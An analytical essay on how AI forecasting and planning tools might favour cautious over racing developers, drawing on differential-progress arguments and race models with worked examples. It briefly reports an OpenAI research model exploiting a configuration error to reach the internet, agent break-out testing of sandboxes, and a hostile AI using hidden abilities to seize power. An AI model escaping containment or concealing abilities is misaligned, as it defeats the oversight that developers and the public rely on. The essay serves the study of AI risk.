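# Criteria for epistemic tools that help cautious actors more than racing actors

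## What it means for a tool to help cautious actors more

An epistemic tool is a system that helps people find out what is true or likely. Examples include a weather forecast, a mortgage calculator that shows a household its payments if interest rates rise by two points, and a newspaper's fact-checking column that traces a politician's claim to the figures behind it. Such tools leave the decision to the user, and they improve the judgement of anyone who consults them, whatever that person's aims.

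AI could make all of these far stronger. *Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a forecasting tool that takes a question in ordinary language, turns it into several precise questions, looks up how often similar events have happened and returns probabilities. Forethought rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters. Its scenario planner would run a situation forward hundreds of times, with AI models playing the governments or companies involved and another model refereeing, and report the turning points. Forethought also sketches a tool for open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as financial disclosures and past conduct. A reader could click on a company's announcement and see the likely incentives behind it.

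Forethought expects these tools to do good on balance, but it treats that as a judgement call and warns that they are "double-edged swords". A good forecast would also help someone planning to gain at other people's expense. And if answers keep improving as the user spends more on inference compute (the computing power that runs a trained model on a question), the richest users could buy the best foresight and outmanoeuvre everyone else. The problem is greatest when several companies or states are competing to build something that could harm all of them and bystanders too, because improving everyone's judgement may then speed up the race.

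### Cautious and racing are roles

A cautious actor will give up speed or position to lower the chance of a shared disaster, while a racing actor will accept a higher chance of one to get ahead or avoid falling behind. They differ in how much added risk they will accept for a given gain in position. Suppose a laboratory could skip three months of safety tests, which would raise its chance of finishing first by 10 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 1 point. If it skips the tests, it is racing in this case. The same laboratory might act cautiously and run them if the gain were only 2 points, or if the added risk were 5. A laboratory that fears disaster as much as anyone may still race because it believes a rival would handle the technology worse.

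The companies that train frontier AI models were both cautious and racing actors in 2026. In early September, OpenAI appealed for a slower race (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Later that month, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). By 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" while proposing limits on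 how capable such systems should become relative to people.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a fuller example. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down while his own company was speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, drew on internal data and staff interviews for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would also wait 14 days after training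 any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

Amodei (2026) made the announcement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also argues for staying in front. He rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He concedes that a leading company has more influence over the others' safety practices and "also accelerates the field". A company can therefore be cautious towards some competitors while racing others. Anthropic gave up time to its American rivals but treated a Chinese lead as something to prevent.

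The length of a pause roughly shows how much an actor will give up. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, that delay uses up nearly half of it and an eleven-day stop about an eighth, provided each day lost at the start of training delays the end by a day.

Observers disagreed about how cautious this was. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction. But he wanted a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation with China, because he thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. The Indian Express noted that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump had opposed even the September call for a voluntary slowdown.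 Anthropic is therefore racing compared with Lifland's position but cautious compared with Huang's.

A blunter complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that no outsider saw the original November date, that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, and that the prospectus for its stock-market listing had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month". But a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this post accepts that something in the schedule moved. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader noted a further sacrifice, the transfer of a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% up on the day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic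 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), but this settles little because index funds had to buy the stock that afternoon.

Designers can't ensure that a tool helps cautious actors more by selling it only to approved customers. A company that buys a forecasting tool to plan a pause in development can use it the next week to plan how to speed up. Whether the tool helps cautious actors more depends on which decisions it improves, and by how much.

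### Uplift and disaster risk

Uplift is how much better an actor does at its own goals with a tool than without it. So a regulator's uplift might be spotting a dangerous project earlier, while a hurried company's might be finding a quicker route to a stronger model. A tool is asymmetric if its effect differs between cautious and racing actors. Unless otherwise specified, "asymmetric" means that cautious actors gain more.

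METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it can be to help cautious actors without also helping racing ones. The public and its regulators wanted to know how fast the risks were growing, and rival developers would have liked to know what was producing that speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that full disclosure risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that commercial sensitivity was also a reason. Anthropic thus withheld useful information from both groups, partly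 in the hope that the racing developers would lose more.

A tool helps cautious actors more if the uplift gap, which is the cautious actor's uplift minus the racing actor's, is positive. People often confuse this gap with the change in disaster risk, which is the chance of a shared disaster with the tool minus the chance without it. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

In a hypothetical case, a cautious actor and a racing actor each face 100 important decisions. Without help, each gets 50 right by its own standards, and the chance of disaster is 10%. Both then get access to a project planner, which helps users find the quickest way to do what they already want to do. Each extra decision the cautious actor gets right lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, while each extra one the racing actor gets right raises it by 0.4 points, because it brings an untested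 system closer.

A fault finder, by contrast, shows users where their own projects are likely to go wrong. The racing actor does not want an accident either, so with this tool an extra right decision by either actor takes off 0.1 points.

| Tool | Cautious actor's uplift | Racing actor's uplift | Uplift gap | Chance of disaster | Change in disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project planner | 20 decisions | 10 decisions | +10 | 12% | +2 points |
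| Fault finder | 10 decisions | 20 decisions | −10 | 7% | −3 points |

The planner helps the cautious actor make 20 better decisions, which remove 2 points of risk, and helps the racing actor make 10, which add 4. It therefore raises total risk by 2 points even though it helps the cautious actor twice as much. The fault finder makes everyone safer, even though most of its help goes to the racing actor.

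In general, let *C* be the cautious actor's uplift and *R* the racing actor's. Let *a* be the risk that each unit of *C* removes and *b* the risk that each unit of *R* adds. The change in disaster risk is then *bR* − *aC*, and if *a* and *R* are positive, risk falls only when *C*/*R* is greater than *b*/*a*. For the planner, *b*/*a* is 4, so if the racing actor makes 10 extra right decisions, the cautious actor would need to make more than 40 for risk to fall. For the fault finder, *b* is negative, so any uplift to either actor reduces risk.

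It is hard to know how large *b*/*a* is in a real race. There is some reason to expect it to exceed 1 for general-purpose tools, since a single racer can cause a disaster that harms everyone, while a cautious company controls little beyond its own conduct. A cautious government with power over the racers would have a much larger *a*.

Even if people care about the chance of disaster, the uplift gap is still useful, mainly because researchers can measure it. They can give a tool to two groups with different instructions and score the decisions, but they can't rerun history to count disasters. The uplift gap has a limitation besides the one in the table, because uplift is measured against an actor's existing goals. If a racing company sees a forecast, concludes that its project is likely to end badly and slows down, the tool has changed the company's role. A score of how well the company pursued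 its old goals will not include that benefit.

### The choice of baseline

Both quantities compare a world that has the tool with one that lacks it, but the world without it may have another tool instead. Suppose a software firm is about to sell its own planner at a price that suits large laboratories, with an uplift of 5 decisions for the cautious actor and 15 for the racing one. With the same effects per decision as before, the chance of disaster would be 15.5%. If the project planner in the table displaces the firm's planner, the chance drops by 3.5 points to 12%, even though the project planner would add 2 points to the risk in a world with no other planner.

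This argument depends on one product displacing the other. A racing actor that uses both may gain more than it would from either alone, and anyone who builds a risky tool has a motive to claim that someone else was about to build it.

If a builder doesn't make a tool, often someone else will make it later. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that markets will supply most valuable AI applications not long after they become feasible, so even a determined builder is unlikely to bring a key one forward by decades. A builder may be able to speed up the most obviously profitable applications by a few weeks or months, and those with weaker commercial incentives by many months or even years. Small shifts can still matter when AI is advancing quickly, because a tool that reduces a risk could then arrive before the capability that creates the risk. On this view, a builder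 deserves credit or blame only for the effects of the tool arriving earlier.

### Six features that may tilt a tool

Six features of a tool bear on who gains from it and what happens to the shared risk.

- If better answers cost more, or if leading developers get the tool first, the actors with the most money and the best connections gain most.
- A tool whose answers improve with long deliberation suits those who can wait, and one that is best at quick answers suits those in a hurry.
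- A tool that reveals risks gives its users reasons to slow down, while one that reveals opportunities gives them reasons to speed up.
- Some outputs, such as a list of flaws to repair, are easier to use for defence, and others are easier to use for gaining an advantage over a rival.
- A tool that makes true claims easier to establish than false ones helps cautious actors if the danger they fear is real.
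- Public findings reach regulators, rivals and critics alike, whereas private findings add to the lead of whoever paid for them.

There appears to be no established standard for judging tools this way, and the list draws on arguments from several literatures. The concern about cost, for example, appears in Forethought's warning about inference compute. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter put it more bluntly, predicting that heavy spenders on AI will extract resources from everyone else. Other parts come from race models, which are mathematical models of competitors who trade safety for speed, and from the case for differential intellectual progress, which means advancing knowledge that reduces risk ahead of knowledge that increases it.

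## The case for advancing understanding ahead of capability

The case for differential intellectual progress began with an argument about technology. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that society probably can't stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, but can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous, and called this differential technological development. In biotechnology, for instance, he wanted to promote vaccines, sensors and protective gear and to delay biological weapons.

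Bostrom also said society should pursue intelligence augmentation and information technology "as vigorously as possible", because they could make people smarter individually and collectively. He conceded in a footnote that they would also help evil people pursue wicked ambitions, but he still thought them worth having on balance. He set a design condition only for surveillance, which was that citizens should be able to watch the agencies that watch them. He even included superintelligence among the technologies to promote, because people would have to face its dangers sooner or later and it could help them with other threats. The principle can therefore support speeding AI up or slowing it down, depending on which risk comes first.

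Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, argues for influencing the order in which technologies arrive instead of banning the bad ones. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce, and they tend to fail when it is cheap, easy to hide and in demand. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. The order of technologies, however, often depends on chance. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and had they come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. Planning and forecasting software is cheap to copy and many people want it, so a ban on the risky versions would probably fail.

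In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the principle from technology to knowledge under the name differential intellectual progress. For AI, this meant that work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety should outpace work on capability. Brian Tomasik broadened the principle again in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He suspects that faster technology in general does net harm, with many exceptions, and that faster social science does net good. He argues that if people in the Middle Ages had rushed to the verge of building general AI, their institutions would also have improved quickly, but not enough to match the centuries of wisdom that the real world gained by waiting.

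Tomasik also warned against "selective reflectiveness", in which most of society slows down to think while the people chasing fast breakthroughs carry on as before. This makes caution less likely to win. A tool that made cautious actors more hesitant but didn't affect racing actors could have this result. It would satisfy the cautious actors' wish to avoid causing harm themselves but let others decide the outcome.

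Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, brought the idea into the academic study of innovation policy. Their starting point was climate change, where governments already promote low-emission technologies to limit the harm from others. They distinguish three ways in which one technology can make another less dangerous:

- A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does when an operator fits it to a coal plant.
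- A defensive technology leaves the risky one as it is and reduces the damage, as a vaccine does.
- A substitute gives similar benefits at lower risk.

The approach works only if somebody can foresee a technology's effects and change the timing of its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. They present the approach as one way to generate options, which policymakers have to weigh alongside other considerations. In the 2024 journal version, they call it "risk-sensitive innovation".

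Bostrom wanted both to speed up defence and to slow down offence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, puts more emphasis on speeding up defence in his idea of defensive acceleration, or def/acc, according to *Beyond Defensive Technology*. This emphasis makes def/acc easier for people who build things to support, and the British start-up programme Entrepreneur First has adopted the name.

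### Understanding and building

The designer of a forecasting tool can't learn from any of these versions which kinds of thinking to improve. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden separates AI that is useful for understanding and predicting the world from AI that is useful for building new technologies. Forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy count as understanding, and coding, robotics and research on AI or biology count as building. He suspects, but isn't confident, that it is good for understanding to be strong relative to building, because new technologies can cause accidents or reach the wrong people, and better understanding could help prevent both.

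This is only useful if it is possible to advance one without advancing the other equally. Finnveden gives four reasons to think it is.

Building usually provides better feedback than analysis does. A programmer can run a piece of code and see within seconds whether it works, while an analyst who advises against a treaty may never learn what the treaty would have done.

Builders can also make more use of precise mathematical models. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge to a known tolerance, but nobody can calculate how a parliament will react to a chemical spill.

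Technology tends to be modular, so specialists can improve one part while knowing little about the rest. Someone judging whether two countries will go to war, however, has to combine military, economic and personal information that doesn't fit together neatly.

The last difference is that tools for understanding deal with more politically contested questions. Many people care for partisan reasons whether a forecast makes their government look bad, which is rarely true of whether a battery holds its charge, so a tool for understanding has to notice and correct political bias.

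Finnveden accepts that all four have exceptions. Forecasters get feedback on tomorrow's weather forecast within a day, for example, and a drug trial can take years. He claims only that the four hold often enough for different methods to work best on each side. A technique for judging arguments that nobody can test directly should help a policy analyst more than it helps a programmer, who can run the program.

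The same reasons suggest that building will advance faster than understanding if nobody intervenes. AI developers can train a model on a vast number of programs that either pass or fail their tests, but they have no comparable stock of questions about treaties with settled answers. Understanding therefore needs deliberate investment just to keep up.

The distinction between understanding and building also differs from the one between cautious and racing actors. Finnveden counts geopolitical strategy as understanding, but a government could use better strategy to win an arms race as easily as to end one. Even if a tool improves understanding, concluding that it lowers the chance of disaster requires a further argument about what people do with that understanding.

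### Most disasters as unforced errors

Finnveden also argues that most of the risk comes from what he calls unforced errors. The vast majority of powerful people do not want AI systems to take control from humanity, but he thinks many of them underestimate the chance of it. If he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about this risk, his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover would more than halve. He says the same of human extinction, which almost nobody wants, and he strongly suspects that the majority could stop the few who do. In *Project ideas*, he adds that analysis would have to be trusted as well as excellent to prevent such mistakes.

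If he is right, a tool that shows people real dangers is safe to give to almost anyone. Like the fault finder described earlier, it would lower the chance of disaster even if racing actors gained more from it than cautious ones.

However, the halving is one person's judgement, and it assumes that everyone who matters ends up well calibrated, which no single tool could achieve. It also leaves out actors who see the danger clearly and go ahead anyway. Amodei, for example, wants to stay in front to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, and a better estimate of the danger would not remove that reason. So the argument is strongest where ignorance or wishful thinking drives the race, and weakest where competitors agree about the danger but do not trust each other.

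People also have to use the tool. Judgmental forecasting, in which people put probabilities on future events and later check how accurate they were, has existed for years without becoming normal practice in government or business. Finnveden guesses that the methods help, but not enough for an outsider who uses them to easily beat an experienced professional who doesn't, and that professions change slowly. He expects AI forecasters to spread more easily, because AI developers already score their systems with numbers and the advantage over human experts will eventually be large.

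Trust in a method also depends on when it is introduced. People accept a method more readily while they still expect it to support their beliefs, and they may turn against it if its first important finding contradicts them. Reliability also takes time to demonstrate. Both are reasons to start using a risk-forecasting tool on ordinary questions well before anyone needs it to decide whether to stop an AI project.

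### Speeding up chosen applications

To put this into practice, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt want people who worry about catastrophe to speed up particular AI applications, including tools for foreseeing problems, negotiating agreements and addressing specific dangers such as engineered pandemics. Their *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives two reasons for preferring this to slowing down risky applications. First, it makes fewer enemies, because nearly everyone can support a beneficial tool whatever else they want. Second, it doesn't require consensus, because anyone can start building a tool that the world lacks, whereas if one investor or developer gives up a profitable project, another can take it over.

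Much of the work Forethought suggests is unglamorous. It includes collecting examples of errors people have made in past decisions, so that developers can train systems to catch them, and writing benchmarks, which are standard tests that give developers a target. In other cases the underlying model may already be good enough, and the obstacle is a poor interface or a lack of trust.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt admit that strong and long-lasting gains will be hard to get, but they think the investment can still be worthwhile in two cases. In the first, the improvement arrives at a crucial time and helps people through a particular challenge, even if the rest of the market catches up soon afterwards. In the second, the improvement persists for a reasonable period because early progress makes later progress easier. Both cases require the builder to bring about some real speed-up.

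A few months could be enough. Suppose that 24 months from now, AI systems become able to design a new pathogen, and that a tool that reliably detects such designs arrives in month 26. That would leave two months without a defence. If a charity speeds up the detector by three months, it arrives in month 23, with a month to install it before the danger begins. The detector would have arrived in month 26 anyway, but speeding it up covers the two months that would have been undefended.

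The example assumes that the charity's work does nothing to speed up the dangerous capability. If *s* is the number of months by which the work brings the detector forward and *k* the number by which it brings the danger forward, the detector catches up by *s* − *k* months. With *s* at 3, these are the outcomes:

| *k*: months by which the danger comes sooner | Danger arrives | Detector arrives | Result |
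|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Month 24 | Month 23 | Detector leads by 1 month |
| 1 | Month 23 | Month 23 | They arrive together |
| 2 | Month 22 | Month 23 | Detector is 1 month late |
| 3 | Month 21 | Month 23 | Detector is still 2 months late |

In the last row the charity has gained nothing, and everybody has three months less to prepare.

### Spillover into AI development

Better reasoning also helps AI developers, and this may be the most serious difficulty. A company that can predict which experiments will succeed wastes less computing power on those that would fail. Tomasik recognized the problem in a 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, where he considered the researcher Carl Shulman's proposals for forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and similar improvements to public decisions. He noted that these would indirectly speed up technology, and asked whether armed forces might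 use them to accelerate an arms race.

People who build forecasting tools reply that the net effect would be bad only if AI developers got better at building AI without getting much better at making it safe, even though safety is in their own interest, and if the other companies, officials and campaigners who could restrain them failed to use the tools effectively. The toolmakers add that they can ask their own forecasters whether the next improvement is likely to do harm, and stop if the answer is yes.

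The answer fails if developers are much better than everyone else at fitting the tools into their daily work, and if the tools neither persuade developers to take safety more seriously nor help them achieve it.

The first of these looks quite likely. AI companies have the newest models, the engineers to adapt them and a habit of using them, while a ministry may need a year to approve a piece of software. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice the earlier rate is consistent with this, although we can't tell from an overall rate how much forecasting or planning tools contributed. On the second, the record from autumn 2026 is mixed. OpenAI did stop training its most capable models, but only after one of them had reached the internet, and it is unclear whether a forecast of that event would have been enough. Asking the forecaster is a safeguard only if toolmakers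 would accept an unwelcome answer, and they are least likely to do so when a competitor is about to release the same product.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt address a narrower version of the objection, which is that work on any AI application might make AI transform the world sooner. For an application far from core AI research, such as automated negotiation, they see only two ways the work could affect this timing. Success might create excitement and attract investment, which would speed AI up, or the work might draw talented people away from other parts of AI, which would slow it down. They expect the net effect to be very small. Tools that automate research are different, because methods developed in one field can help automate another.

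In those cases, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt compare the benefit of having the tool early with what the world would have gained from the extra time. Suppose an automated safety researcher would lower the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point but bring advanced AI forward by two months. If each month of preparation would have lowered the chance by 0.2 points, losing two months raises it by 0.4, and building the tool is still a good idea. If each month would have lowered it by 0.6 points, losing two raises it by 1.2, and the tool makes things worse. People disagree about the value of a month by more than that, which is why Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that any single answer will satisfy everyone. They add that the world will lose more by giving up useful applications as AI takes over more of the important work.

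This suggests that designers should start with tools that have little to do with training models, such as negotiation aids or checkers of public claims. An assistant that plans experiments could speed up development of the next model in many more ways, even if its builder intends it for safety research.

### Swamping by the market

A second worry is that the effort will make no difference. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If a charity improves an application, businesses that would have done the same work may leave it to the charity, so that progress returns to its old path once the funding stops. Automated programming may also become so cheap that anyone could reproduce two years of the charity's work in an afternoon.

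Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that markets can take a year or two to adjust, and that a builder can choose areas where markets barely operate. For example, no company earns much by warning the public about a risk its own customers create. Work that depends on people's participation, or on experiments limited by the speed of biological processes, is also harder to automate. A successful demonstration may change the market by showing buyers that a kind of tool is possible.

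A related danger is building something that the next generation of AI makes obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Finnveden connects this with the "bitter lesson", the observation in AI research that methods that exploit more computing power usually overtake those that rely on human expertise. In his Forethought essay, he therefore recommends projects that benefit from cheaper computing and advises against competing on things that industry badly wants anyway, such as better general-purpose agents. Hand-written rules for forecasting elections would probably not last. A system that automatically writes forecasting questions and later checks the answers would become more useful as computing gets cheaper, because it could produce millions of questions for training and testing.

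These replies work well for tools with weak commercial demand, but such tools also tend to have few users and little money for upkeep. Michael Nielsen (2024), a researcher at the Astera Institute, looks for a remedy in aligning the values and institutions of a liberal society, including its markets, with differential technological development. On that view, changing what buyers, insurers or regulators will pay for achieves much more than building a tool to fill one gap.

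### General models improve both sides

The last objection challenges the distinction between understanding and building. A modern forecasting tool is largely a general-purpose language model with some software around it, and there is no clear boundary between improving its forecasts and improving its general reasoning. Work that improves its forecasts may improve its programming just as much. This case is the bottom row of the table, where both dates move by three months.

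Finnveden's best reply is to concentrate on getting more out of models instead of making them more capable. Suppose a company trained an AI to predict share prices. The system might develop powerful methods and interesting ideas about how the world works, but the company would see only a list of prices. Research on eliciting and checking this hidden knowledge could turn the same model into a useful adviser. One approach is scalable oversight, which helps people supervise systems that know more than they do, for instance by breaking a long argument into steps that a person can spot-check. It should matter most where answers can't be tested quickly, which, by Finnveden's first reason, is usually the case in work on understanding. Finnveden also argues that a hostile AI could probably use its hidden abilities to try to seize power, so it is safer if people know about them.

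The reply does not remove the problem, because better elicitation helps developers use a model for any goal, including racing. Finnveden is not fully confident that practising elicitation on forecasting and strategy would leave fewer model abilities that people cannot elicit. It is plausible that better elicitation would help understanding more than building, and researchers could test this by giving forecasters and programmers the same method and comparing how much each group improves.

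He also proposes training specific to forecasting, little of which would help someone write better code. For events a day or so ahead, some AI systems could write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others could answer them, and others could check the answers against the paper. Forecasts from one to twelve months ahead would produce too little data for this kind of training, but enough to show which kinds of reasoning tend to succeed. Beyond a year there are no results to learn from, so people would have to judge the reasoning themselves, using what they had learned from the shorter forecasts.

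Researchers could give a model practice at longer-range forecasting by training it only on documents from before a certain date and asking it what happened next. This has proved harder than it sounds, because web pages change after publication and can give the answer away. One research team limited its system to a few websites with reliable dates, so it couldn't use most of the web. People can't be tested this way because, unlike a newly trained model, they already know what happened over the past three years. Finnveden concludes that experiments on which AI arguments lead people towards the truth may have to start soon, since researchers must wait for the events to happen.

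## What information does to competitors in a race

A forecaster trained in these ways would give its users better information, and someone who makes a decision alone can't be worse off for having it. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell defined one source of information as better than another if adding noise to the first could reproduce the second. He showed that every decision-maker does at least as well with the better source. For example, a walker who never carries an umbrella can ignore a free weather forecast and be no worse off, or use it to take an umbrella on days when rain is likely. The result assumes that the walker knows how reliable the forecast is.

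A forecast can leave people worse off when others also hear it and react. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can make everyone worse off by ruining their chance to insure one another. Imagine two farmers on opposite banks of a river that will flood one bank this year and destroy $10,000 of crops. While neither knows which bank, both would agree to split the loss, and each would lose $5,000 for certain. If they learn from a perfect forecast which bank will flood before they sign, the lucky farmer refuses. So before the forecast comes out, each faces an even chance of losing $10,000, which is worse for anyone who dislikes risk. The unlucky farmer gains nothing by ignoring the forecast, because the neighbour has heard it too.

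Competitors have the same problem with position information, which shows who is ahead in a race and by how much. Even if a laboratory ignores a report on its rivals' progress, it can't make them ignore a report on its own.

### A race that the best score always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out what such knowledge does to the chance of disaster. They had a race to build the first powerful AI in mind, but the model fits any race with a large prize for arriving first. Its rules are short:

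- Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the technology.
- The winner's project succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
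- Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival succeeds first.

A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The capability range *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If *µ* is 10, this rarely changes who wins, but if *µ* is 0.5, it outweighs any difference in skill.

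For each of three states of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 1.5.

In the first case, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, so both choose the same safety level *s* and each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/*µ*. Each extra win is worth *se*, because the team gets *s* instead of *s*(1 − *e*). But in the half of races that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now one percentage point more likely. Gain and loss balance when *se*/*µ* equals ½, so *s* is *µ*/2*e*, capped at 1. Here *s* is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%.

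When capabilities are private, each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's. A strong team will probably win anyway, so cutting corners mostly endangers its own success, while a weak team has less to lose. In equilibrium *s* is *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to a maximum of 1, which is *x*/2 here. The more capable team always wins, so the risk is 1 − *x*/2 averaged over the capability of the better team. Integrating (1 − *x*/2)(2*x*/2.25) from 0 to 1.5 gives exactly 50%. As a quick check, the better of two random draws is on average two-thirds of the way up the range, at 1, and a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5.

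The general formula in the 2013 report is 1 − *µn*/((*n* + 1)(*ne* − *e* + 1)) for *n* teams, as long as *µ* is less than *ne* − *e* + 1. Here *µn* means *µ* times *n*. Misreading it as *µ* to the power *n*, which appears in the neighbouring formula, would give 62.5% instead of 50%.

When capabilities are public, only the gap between the teams, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the team behind must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to that team, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. These values are equal when *s* is Δ/*e*, so the leader can be that safe without tempting the other team to overtake. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 1 or more allows complete safety, but only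 one race in nine has a lead that large. The average chance of disaster across all races is 51.9%, found by integrating (1 − Δ) × 2(1.5 − Δ)/2.25 from 0 to 1.

When enmity and the capability range are both reduced to 0.5, teams that know nothing choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50%. With private knowledge, the safety level *s* is *x*/1.5. The better team's average capability is a third, so the average safety level is 0.22 and the risk is 77.8%. With public knowledge, *s* is 2Δ. The average gap is a sixth, so the average safety level is a third and the risk is 66.7%. Direct integration gives the same two figures. The last column covers the case where skill matters far more than cutting corners.

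| What the two teams know | Range 1.5, enmity 1 | Range 0.5, enmity 0.5 | Range 10, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 77.8% | 1.3% |
| Both capabilities | 51.9% | 66.7% | 9.7% |

Public knowledge is slightly worse than private knowledge in the first column and clearly better in the second. Lower enmity explains the change. Halving enmity lets a leader double its safety level at any given gap, because the team behind cares less about losing. A team that knows only its own capability raises its safety level by a third. If the range stayed at 0.5 and enmity went back to 1, private and public knowledge would both give 83.3%.

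In the last column, under private knowledge the winner is careless only if it is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. Under public knowledge, the teams only have to be close. As the range grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close.

The teams also lose from this knowledge. In the first column, each team's expected payoff is half the chance of success, so it falls from 0.375 to 0.25 when both learn their own capability, and to 0.24 when they also learn each other's. Each team would still want the knowledge, because if only one team learned something in secret, its rival's behaviour wouldn't change and, by Blackwell's result, the knowledge couldn't leave it worse off.

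In this column, learning about themselves adds 25 points to the risk from competing teams, while learning about the rival adds only 2. A tool that helps a laboratory see how close it is to its own goal could thus do more harm than one that helps it track competitors. Whether it does depends on how much the laboratory already knew. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because organisations knew their budgets and staff but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that can follow benchmark scores from one model to the next probably know a good deal more.

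### Adding luck

A common objection to this model is that its result depends on a sharp cutoff between winning and losing. A team whose score is higher by a thousandth wins everything, so near a tie a tiny cut in safety can win the whole prize. Anything that makes the cutoff less sharp makes cutting corners less attractive. Ignorance does this, which is one reason it looks so safe in the model. In a real race, nobody is sure who will win, and the company that comes second may still earn a great deal.

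The model already partly covers the point about second place, since a valuable second place amounts to lower enmity. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* raises the related possibility that a developer may prefer a rival's victory to an accident by either side, and so decide that the extra chance of winning isn't worth the loss of safety.

The point about uncertainty needs a different model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept the earlier set-up but let luck affect the result. If *k* is a team's capability minus its safety level, its chance of winning is exp(*mk*) divided by the sum of exp(*mk*) for both teams, which economists call a logistic contest function. The decisiveness *m* is how strongly a small lead in *k* raises the chance of winning. When *m* is 0, both teams are equally likely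 to win, and as *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

The effect is clearest for two teams that know they are exactly tied. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 × *m*/4. Setting the gain against the loss as before gives a safety level of 2/(*me*), or 1 if that is larger. With an enmity of 0.9, the formulas give these values:

| Decisiveness | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Safety level of two tied teams |
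|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0 |

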